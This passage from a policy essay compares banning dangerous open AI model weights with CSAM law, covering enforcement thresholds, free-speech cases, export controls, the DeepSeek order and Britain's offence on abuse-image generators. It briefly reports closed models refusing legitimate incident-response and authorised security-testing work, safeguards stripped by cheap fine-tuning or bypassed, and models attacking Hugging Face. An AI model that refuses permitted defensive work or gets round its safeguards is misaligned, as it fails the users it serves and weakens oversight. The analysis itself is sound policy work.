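Some people have to handle the images to investigate and try the offences. Ohio's law made exceptions for medical, scientific, governmental, judicial and other purposes, and listed physicians, prosecutors and judges among the people who could rely on them. Because the law covered nude pictures of children generally, it also exempted parents with pictures of their own child.

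U.S. federal law offers a narrower defence to a person charged with possession. He must have had fewer than three items and promptly either taken reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This protects somebody who stumbles on an image but not somebody who builds a collection for research. Since 2006, federal courts have had to refuse even defence lawyers' requests to copy the images, as long as the government makes them reasonably available for inspection at one of its facilities.

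NCMEC needs special legal treatment because its analysts routinely view the images. A section of the U.S. Code shields it and its staff from most lawsuits and criminal charges arising from their CyberTipline work, and a companion section limits providers' liability.

These exceptions cover few people, most of whom work for an organisation that can vouch for them. A host that finds a known abuse image in an ordinary customer's account can safely assume that no exception applies.

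New pictures are harder to judge. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, and two days later Google closed his account. He lost his email, his contacts, his phone number and years of family photographs. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022, found a second father, in Texas, with almost the same story.

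This mistake came from software Google used to try to recognise abuse in new images. A hash list could not have caused it, because nobody had seen the photographs before. The father's reason for taking the pictures made them lawful, and that reason cannot be determined from the pixels.

### What lawful users do with open weights

If the law treated prohibited weights as it treats CSAM, it would need exceptions for far more people. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes how the British law firm and others choose between open and closed models. The firms often prefer closed models for drafting and general analysis, but use open weights when the data must not leave their own computers, as with classified documents or confidential communications between lawyer and client.

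Researchers also have reason to prefer a downloaded model because their copy stays the same. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it, which may make an experiment impossible to repeat. With a downloaded model, researchers can also examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. Mishcon de Reya adds that some work needs a record that a court or regulator can check later.

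Open weights also let people adapt a model they could not afford to train. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) draws on his experience as an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. He cites a survey which found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips on which AI models run best. The United States and China together had nearly as many cloud regions with such chips as the rest of the world. An agency in a country without such a region can send its data abroad, or download a smaller model, adapt it to local needs and run it on an ordinary server. Gomes accepts that access to foreign models has become much cheaper, but an agency using them would still depend on a foreign company and its government.

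All this is hard to value. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they drew on related work. They cite an estimate that open science contributes €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output. Most of that is unrelated to AI, so the figure supports only the general point that people get value from things they can freely reuse.

A ban would stop some of these uses and hide others. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research company, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Breaking an employer's rule is much less risky than breaking a criminal law, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people would defy a ban on weights. But it suggests that many of those who did would be ordinary employees trying to get their work done.

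### Cyber defence and the evidence of misuse

The best-known example of a lawful use is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its own systems in July 2026. The company switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 after closed models refused the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms this and adds that the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Because Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the data also did not have to leave the company.

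The company did not name the models that refused. Fortune reported two weeks later that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". That wording suggests the closed models did some of it.

People drew larger conclusions from the episode than the disclosure supports. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said it showed there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would perform (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack and that open ones allowed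 the work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but his account of his staff's experience could still be accurate.

Mishcon de Reya describes the same difficulty in authorised security testing, where a client pays a tester to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The firm says closed models often refuse this work even when the tester has written permission, which leaves local open weights as the only reliable option. It would prefer developers to offer less restricted models to accountable professionals. If they did, banning a dangerous open model would disrupt these users' work much less.

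The evidence that criminals have done serious damage with open weights is thinner than the debate might suggest. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini also reports that the security company Sysdig had found what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but she does not say what kind of model carried it out. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against taking this as evidence of safety, because models were improving quickly and nobody was systematically watching for dangerous abilities before release.

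Experiments show that misuse would be easy to attempt. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than twenty cents, through a service that let customers retrain it. They did the same to an open model. The important difference is that OpenAI can shut down a customer's altered version, but nobody can do that to a copy on a private machine. The damage a person could then do depends on the model's abilities, and Mishcon de Reya calls the public evidence on whether current models are dangerous enough to justify restrictions "incomplete".

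### The wrong file and the lawful holder

Authorities may mistakenly act against a file that is not the prohibited one, or against someone who should have been allowed to use the prohibited file.

Two different files practically never share a modern cryptographic hash, so a host that finds an exact match can be nearly certain that it has found the listed model. The host learns nothing about the customer from the match, because a hospital's copy of GLM 5.2 would have the same hash as a security team's or a criminal gang's.

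The legal exceptions for possessing child sexual abuse images are so narrow that identifying a file is almost enough to determine whether possessing it is lawful. Even a perfect match to a widely used AI model does little to establish whether someone possesses it lawfully, so better matching would prevent few of the most serious enforcement mistakes.

A host would again misidentify some files if it also had to find altered copies. If a test found one of Alibaba's Qwen models dangerous, some of its many descendants would presumably share the danger, while others would have lost the ability or never had it. Removing the whole family would therefore take down harmless models, just as a perceptual hash flags innocent images when its matching threshold is too loose. The list itself might also be wrong if the original test had overestimated what the model could do, in which case an exact hash would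 help the authorities remove a harmless model.

### When acting is worth the risk of a mistake

A simple rule shows how sure the authorities should be before they act. Suppose that a host has flagged a case, and that the probability that it is harmful is *h*. If it is harmful, acting averts harm worth *B*. If it is lawful, acting destroys value worth *C*. On average, acting gains *h* × *B* and loses (1 − *h*) × *C*, so it is worthwhile when:

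*hB* > (1 − *h*)*C*

Adding *hC* to both sides gives *h*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the rule:

act when *h* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

| Harm averted (*B*) | Value lost by mistake (*C*) | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

If failing to stop a harmful use is as bad as mistakenly stopping a lawful one, the authorities should act only when harm is more likely than not. If it is ten times as bad, a chance of harm of about 9% is enough to justify acting.

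The bar also depends on which action the authorities take, because each action has a different *C*. If half of a host's automatic matches are wrong, it may still be right to hide every matching picture for an hour while somebody looks, since wrongly hiding a holiday photograph does its owner very little harm. Closing the account and calling the police harms an innocent customer far more, so the host should wait until somebody has checked the picture. In the San Francisco case, Google went on imposing the harm after the police investigation had reduced *h* almost to zero.

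Deleting a confirmed abuse image almost certainly prevents serious harm and destroys nothing of value, so the case for acting is overwhelming. Removing model weights can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Suppose a million people have a model worth $1,000 to each of them, and ten of them would use it to attempt a biological attack. The authorities cannot tell who the ten are, so any given holder has a one in 100,000 chance of being among them. Taking the model away from everyone would destroy $1 billion of value, so it is worthwhile only if it averts more than about $100 million of harm for each of the ten.

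An ordinary fraud would fall far short of that, but a pandemic might not. If a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and access to the model raised each attacker's chance of causing one by one in a thousand, *B* would be $10 billion. The ban would then save a hundred times what it cost, even though 999,990 of the million holders were innocent. If access raised the chance by only one in a million, *B* would be $10 million and the ban would cost ten times what it saved. The ban breaks even at one in 100,000, and nobody has good enough data to tell whether the added chance from a given model is higher or lower than that.

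*B* counts only the harm that enforcement prevents, so it shrinks if the attackers can copy the file again or switch to a similar model, or if another holder can cause the same catastrophe. Barnett and two critics of nonproliferation, Kapoor and Narayanan, could all accept the rule and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much danger the weights add and how much of it a ban could remove.

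An argument from a very large *B* also needs limits, or it would justify banning almost anything. Someone who assumed that chemistry textbooks slightly raised terrorists' chances of killing millions could defend banning those too. Waiting for proof could allow too much, because the proof might be an attack. Better tests would narrow the dispute, especially ones that compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with a search engine and older software.

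A mistaken restriction also does less harm if a government imposes it before a developer releases the model. No hospital or security team has built anything on the model yet, so a month's delay for testing means losing a month of possible use. Once a million people depend on the model, taking it away does far more harm and prevents less, since some of them will keep copies. The same rule that makes it hard to justify seizing a model from its users may justify delaying its release on fairly weak evidence.

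The US government has already acted on that kind of evidence against closed models. Forlini reports that in June 2026 officials used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. Anthropic kept both sets of weights, so the government could correct a mistaken ban by letting the company resume distribution, or correct a mistaken resumption by making it stop again.

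### Whether publishing weights counts as speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The argument dates to the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed encryption as a weapon and told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

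Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. The panel said it was not holding that all software is speech, and it did not rule on code that only machines can read. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Hollywood studios won the next important case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), against Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but held that Congress could restrict what this program did, and Corley had to take it down. A restriction aimed at a program's function must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A government can meet that standard far more easily than the one courts apply to laws aimed at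 ideas.

Weights fit the reasoning in Corley's case better than the reasoning in Bernstein's. Nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading three trillion numbers, although researchers do publish weights so that others can study them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, chiefly because they work as instructions to machines rather than communication between people.

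The best reply is based on what a model produces. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use the technology to create their own speech. Their argument was not about weights, but a publisher of weights could extend it by comparing a ban on a model to a ban on printing presses. Peter Salib, another law professor, argues that the outputs are not protected because no person chose to say them. The courts have not settled the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's words were speech.

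The government's reason for banning a model would matter too. Many models can both break into computers and explain how to make a virus. Banning a model because it can break into computers would regulate a function, as in Corley's case, but a court might see a ban based on the model's explanations as a restriction on information and demand a stronger justification.

The dispute over printable guns is closest to the problem of weights, because the files are useful mainly to a machine and nobody can take them back once they are published. In 2013 the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making guns on a 3D printer. The company sued and asked the courts to let it publish the files until the case was decided. In 2016 an appeals court refused by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority observed that anything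 the company posted in the meantime would stay online for good, even if the government later won. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the government was censoring speech in advance. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to block publication, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people.

A court hearing a challenge to MacCarthy's plan might reason the same way and keep a model unpublished while the lawsuit continued. The plan would still require official permission to publish, and if weights counted as speech, it would need clear standards, short deadlines and a prompt appeal to a judge, all of which the licensing scheme in Bernstein lacked. Punishing someone for keeping a copy at home would be harder to defend. The government could not identify a child whom the copy was hurting, and would have to persuade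 a court that the model was more like a defence secret than a chemistry book.

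## Demand from governments and companies

Governments forbid people to keep defence secrets because they want to use the secrets themselves. They have no such motive for banning child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which no government openly seeks for its own use. Police hold the images as evidence, and NCMEC keeps them so that companies can recognise copies. In 2015 the FBI ran a seized abuse site for about two weeks to identify its visitors, and defence lawyers challenged the tactic in court. In contrast, many governments want capable AI models, including some that would have to enforce a ban on dangerous ones.

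Companies are another source of demand for model weights but not for CSAM. Demand for abuse images comes mostly from individuals acting in secret. Individuals, companies and states all want model weights, and each group would respond differently to a ban.

### How much companies rely on open models

The best evidence of corporate demand concerns Chinese models, the ones American officials have most often threatened to restrict. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. By then people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and Qwen was the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A US government evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

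These figures are only a rough guide to demand. A company that starts a hundred servers may download the same model a hundred times, so a billion downloads could come from far fewer users. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, often to save money, and a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in its figures. Token counts measure the amount of text processed, so a token from a cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive model.

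The share of derivatives is probably the best indicator of who would suffer from a ban. An OpenRouter customer can often change models by editing a line of code, but a company that has retrained Qwen on its own records would have to choose another base model, repeat the training and test the result.

Many companies already have alternatives in place. Airbnb's customer-service software used thirteen models, some of them American, though chief executive Brian Chesky said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Qwen because Qwen was fast and cheap. American companies also earn money by selling access to Chinese models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM 5.2, offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If the US government banned one of these models, Amazon would lose a product but still have many others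 to sell.

### What a ban does to the price

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), by the economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, examines what happens when a government bans something people still want, with drugs as the main example. When police arrest more dealers, supplying drugs becomes more expensive, because dealers spend more on hiding and bribery and want higher pay for risking prison. Dealers pass these costs on to buyers.

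The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 5%. Total spending then rises by 4.5%, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. The table gives the results of the same price rise at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Change in purchases | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +10% |
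| −0.5 | −5% | +4.5% |
| −1 | −10% | −1% |
| −2 | −20% | −12% |

Demand is inelastic when its elasticity is between 0 and −1. In that range, stricter enforcement reduces drug use but increases the money spent on drugs. In a competitive market, sellers' costs roughly equal what buyers pay, so more of society's resources go into growing, smuggling and hiding drugs and into bearing punishment. Becker, Murphy and Grossman concluded that when demand and supply respond little to price, a ban is not worth enforcing unless the product has negative social value, meaning the harm it does outweighs what its users gain. They also argued that taxing a legal product could sometimes reduce its use by more than the best-enforced ban would.

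CSAM easily meets that condition, so a ban on it is justified even if demand is very inelastic. It is much harder to say whether a particular set of weights meets it, because most holders would benefit from the model and harm nobody.

The theory applies less well to files than to drugs, because a copy costs almost nothing to make. The main burdens on users are effort and legal risk, so a ban that makes a free file harder to find does not give traffickers more money to spend on evading the police. The theory applies more directly where people sell access. Customers in the Operation Alice case paid up to €215 for abuse material, and a criminal who ran a banned model on expensive chips would presumably charge for it too. A crackdown that left him with fewer competitors could raise his income.

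Drug users also have to keep buying drugs, while someone who has a file can use it for years. A ban therefore discourages new downloaders more than existing holders, who have already made the effort to get the file and face only the risk of keeping it.

Percentages are not much help here either, because a ban may raise the cost of a free model from almost nothing to something substantial. It is more useful to ask who would give the model up. Let *V* be the value of a banned model to a user, *S* the value of the best lawful substitute, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *e* the cost of the extra effort. A user who cares only about these things keeps the model if:

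*V* − *S* > *pF* + *e*

Suppose a banned model would save a company $300,000 a year over the next best one. If the company has a 5% chance each year of being caught and would lose $10 million in fines and contracts, the expected penalty is $500,000 a year. That is more than the model saves, so the company would be better off switching. A criminal group that expects to make $2 million from a fraud that no lawful model would help with would be better off keeping the banned model, even with the same chance of being caught and the same penalty. The group might also be harder to catch, since it has no auditors and no employees who would report it.

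A ban would therefore deter some individuals more easily than others. A hobbyist can switch to another model almost as easily as Airbnb can, and may do so to avoid a small risk. Someone who wants a model because it will help with an attack has no such alternative. A ban could persuade nearly all individuals to delete their copies and still fail to stop the people it was meant for, which is Peng's complaint. People who seek abuse images have no lawful substitute either. Many Kidflix suspects were already in police records, which suggests that some of these people are hard to deter, but deterring the rest still does some good.

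The formula also supports a narrow ban. If the government banned only models that had failed a safety test, a company that needed to keep its data on its own machines could choose a different open-weight model. A ban on all Chinese models, or on open-weight models generally, would lower *S* and give many more companies a reason to resist.

For a government agency, *F* may be zero. The state that writes the ban can exempt its own agencies, and courts usually cannot make a foreign government pay. A government's decision depends on how much it wants the model, whether it can get something as good elsewhere, and how other governments would react.

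### The US government as customer and controller

In 2026, the U.S. government both wanted and restricted Anthropic's model Claude within a few months. FedScoop reports that millions of federal employees have used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals. But Anthropic had argued for months with the Defense Department, which complained that the company's limits kept it from using Claude freely enough. In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, written by the law firm Polsinelli for government contractors, describes a six-month phase-out. A court blocked parts of the government's action in March.

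The government then decided that other people had too much access. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon said it had found a way around the safeguards, which would give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

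The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately tell which customers were foreign, so it cut off everyone. This is good evidence that a company within reach of the law will obey a costly order and may do more than it requires. However, Anthropic had little choice, because customers used the models through its own service, where anyone could see whether it had complied.

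Officials eased the controls in stages. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. About 100 American organisations that ran or defended critical infrastructure regained access. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. The National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, so the two models returned on different terms.

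Abuse images have no powerful capabilities that a government would want to share with trusted partners. A government that controls an AI model can treat it as an asset to share with chosen users, and it may be reluctant to destroy it. This approach had a benefit in June, because it gave people defending hospitals or power companies a tool before attackers had it. It also made other governments nervous. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. The United States cannot switch off weights that another government has already downloaded, so controls on American closed models can increase foreign demand for open ones.

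### The DeepSeek order

The US government has also banned its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model that Americans may otherwise use freely. A notice published on 20 October 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, told the agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their computers. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) identifies the notice as 2026-21447. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had issued the order on 24 July under a 2018 law on risky suppliers, but the public did not see it for almost three months.

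*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order does not apply to private businesses or individuals. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 without a national ban. Governments have found it much easier to stop their own staff from using a model than to stop everyone else.

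ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists Mullin's reasons as data stored on servers in China, personal details collected when people open an account, and security flaws in the iPhone app. These are mainly objections to DeepSeek's own service and have little to do with dangerous abilities. An agency that ran the weights on a machine with no internet connection would not send anything to China. The order still covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", even when an agency runs them on its own machines.

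That phrase will be hard to apply. DeepSeek has published smaller models that it made by training versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model. An American company might build a product on one of them and consider it a Llama product. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says that affected contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including into what their subcontractors supplied, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it. The results of these inquiries will depend on how well software companies have recorded where their models came from.

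The order does not cover national security systems, and agencies could ask for an exception if removing DeepSeek would interfere with critical work. The secretary must review the order every year. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders, though the civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek's technology.

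Officials have been more cautious about acting against DeepSeek itself. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of several departments had approved adding the company to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies linked to industrial-scale distillation of American models. Mullin's order two months earlier had named only DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the order's privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones.

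### Two governments that promote open models

Both governments had encouraged open models a year earlier. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said the United States needed its own leading open models because such models could become global standards in business and research. Three days later, China published a plan for global AI governance that called for "safe and reliable open-source platforms", according to China Innovation Watch's *China rallies world for AI rules* (2025). Each government hoped that companies abroad would build on its country's models.

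Other governments have built on foreign open models, even in projects meant to make them more independent. The National Law Review notes that the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think model is based on Qwen, and that Singapore moved its main language model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from open models. If the United States or China prohibited one of these base models, it would be asking another government to give up part of its national programme.

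China has since reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its AI models. In July 2026, Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relayed a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had spent a month discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits might cover both open-weight and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also suggested punishing leaks of private models under national security law.

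The ministry's October draft was less restrictive toward open models. It would restrict exports of the core technology of advanced models, including their weights, but would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and give automatic licences to some other open-source exports. One threshold is 2 trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, though its weights are already public. News reports differ on whether the threshold applies to every model of that size or only to those trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked.

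Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the public had until 15 November to comment. The draft would therefore let China keep selling access to its models abroad while officials decided whether anyone there could have the weights. If officials granted open-source licences as easily as the draft implies, little would change for people who download Chinese models, but officials could still stop a particular release.

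American export law has a similar gap. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May but has not formally removed it. Both the American rule and the Chinese draft are designed mainly to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals. A ban meant to prevent a biological attack would have to focus on published weights, because the developer of a closed model can still refuse a dangerous customer.

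One government's restrictions on a model can also make a rival government want it more. Outlook India reported that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that China should develop an equivalent. If the Chinese government came to believe it needed such a model for its defence, the threat of American penalties would probably not dissuade it from pursuing one.

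### Whether cooperation on CSAM carries over

MacCarthy proposes to deal with foreign supply through cooperation, especially with China. MacCarthy argues that this is feasible because US and Chinese police already act against child abuse networks and "cyber scam centers that prey on Americans".

In August 2011 the United States and China announced that they had jointly closed a large network of Chinese-language pornography sites, some of which carried child abuse images. American authorities had arrested the man accused of running it from New York. Neither government had to give up anything it valued, because both had outlawed the images, neither wanted them for itself, and the suspect was a private individual. The two countries have no extradition treaty, but in a case like this each can arrest the people in its own territory. Scam centres are a similar target because they steal from both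 American and Chinese citizens.

A request to suppress Chinese weights would be very different, because the publisher might be Alibaba or Moonshot, which the Chinese government wants to succeed, and might have broken no Chinese law. Chinese officials would also wonder whether the US government was calling a model dangerous because it competed with American ones, particularly after American officials had called for sanctions over distillation. Americans would be just as suspicious if China asked them to withdraw a model made by Meta or Nvidia.

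The police cooperation shows that the two governments can work together despite their rivalry, but it is poor evidence that either would suppress something it wanted to keep. The precedent applies best when a criminal group has used a model to attack hospitals or try to make a pathogen. Police in each country could share evidence and arrest the suspects within their reach without agreeing on which weights to ban.

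They might also agree on a few exceptionally dangerous models. China's commerce ministry justified its export draft partly by the risk that "non-state actors" would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, a concern close to MacCarthy's. A government that fears terrorists more than it values one release might ask a developer to withhold the weights. But it could still keep the model for itself, and the other government would have to decide whether it could accept that. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help them compare evidence of danger but does not commit either to remove a file.

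MacCarthy also makes an argument that depends less on goodwill. He wants Washington to make passing its safety checks a condition of selling any AI model in the United States, and thinks that exempting open models would give up an incentive for China to cooperate. The requirement would put real pressure on a company such as Z.ai, which sells its models through an American cloud provider, but less on a developer that gives weights away to gain influence in other countries. Washington would also have to be willing to use the threat, and its hesitation over the Entity List suggests that it is wary of a quarrel with Beijing.

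### Different rules for each group

The government could use routine checks and fines to enforce a ban among companies. It could require companies that host or sell models to remove prohibited ones, and ask large business users to record which model each product is based on. Losing public contracts would often be punishment enough, since most companies could switch to another model. The DeepSeek order already works much like this for contractors. A similar rule for other companies should give them time to replace a retrained model and make exceptions where no substitute exists.

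Police and courts should treat individuals who possess prohibited model weights more leniently than those who supply them. Many hobbyists would give up a prohibited model after a public warning and its removal from the main sites, and searching their computers would take a lot of work for little benefit. Mass surveillance would be least likely to find the people most determined to keep the model. Police would do better to investigate people who sell or republish prohibited weights, or whose other conduct suggests that they are planning an attack, and courts could reserve long sentences for them. CSAM law can be stricter about simple possession because the images have almost no lawful use and each viewing does further harm.

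Dealing with states requires a different approach because nobody can fine or arrest them. A government that bans a model should say whether its own military and intelligence agencies may keep it, since other governments will ask. It can seek joint action with those governments against criminals, and offer them market access in return for withholding a model that both sides consider dangerous. It would be harder for each side to check that the other had kept such a promise. Until they can, the designers of an American ban should assume that at least one foreign government will keep the weights, and perhaps let its companies publish them.

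## Models built to generate abuse imagery

AI models built to produce child sexual abuse images are stored as weights, like Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2, but morally they belong with CSAM. They have almost no lawful use, no legitimate company needs one, and no government has asked to keep one. They are therefore a good test of why other weights are hard to police. If hosts and police can suppress these models about as well as they suppress abuse images, the main reason is that people use other weights lawfully and disagree about banning them. If these models keep circulating even where everyone wants them gone, the file format must be part of the problem.

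Offenders usually retrain an ordinary image model on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the retrained models. Every picture these models produce is new, so no hash list contains it yet. A picture made to look like a real child hurts that child much as Amy was hurt. The harm is still mostly additive, so a ban is worth having even if it misses many copies.

### The British offence

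Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes the model itself illegal. It forbids people to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Older British law allows up to ten years for making a single indecent photograph of a child, so someone who built a model and generated images with it could face a longer sentence for the images than for the model.

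A person charged with possession has a defence if he proves that someone sent him the file unasked and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying the file also has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Other defences cover people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Having a legitimate reason is not a general defence, although it is one under British law for people charged with possessing the images themselves.

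Hosts get more protection than individuals, who lose their defence once they have cause to suspect what a file is. An internet company does not commit the offence by storing a customer's file if it did not actually know what the file was when it was uploaded, and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. Like the American reporting law, section 72 does not require a host to check the files it stores.

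The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence in section 72 did not take effect then. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires separate regulations from the Secretary of State to start it, and lets the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide when to start their own versions. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, describes a first group of provisions that began on 29 June, but section 72 was not among them. The government's legislation website still marked the section as "prospective" in late August. Several new pornography offences followed on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), which does not mention section 72. The published accounts of the November changes do not indicate that the offence has started.

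A similar but differently worded offence in section 99, covering tools that make fake intimate images of adults, did come into force in June. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it.

| | Section 72: child abuse images | Section 99: fake intimate images of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Making, adapting, supplying |
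| How a court decides what the tool is for | Whether someone made or adapted it for that use | Whether a reasonable person would think so |
| Defence for a careful developer | None specifically | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

The offence covering tools that make sexual abuse images of children includes possession, but the offence covering tools that make fake intimate images of adults does not. Both offences can apply to the same kind of file. Parliament treated possession differently because adults can consent to such images and children cannot, so a tool that makes fake intimate images of adults may have a lawful use.

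### Permission to test

A developer who tests whether an image model will produce abuse imagery creates an illegal image if it does. The British government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that this risk of prosecution prevented developers from testing their safeguards.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, which could cover section 72 and the older offences of making and possessing abuse images. Testers could then examine a suspect file to find out whether it was built to generate abuse imagery, or check whether an ordinary model could produce it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government said it would be able to authorise AI developers and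 charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed.

The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. It does not require any developer to test a model. A good result for an open-weight model is evidence only about the version tested, because an offender can retrain a copy afterwards.

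### Four files under the British wording

An adapter made to generate abuse imagery is the easiest file to classify. It cannot produce a picture without a larger model, but section 72 covers anything made to help create the images. Prosecutors could cite the pictures used to train it or the way its maker described it to buyers. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of one child would be harder to classify, because a parent might conceivably make an identical file for birthday cards. The case would then depend on evidence about the person who made it.

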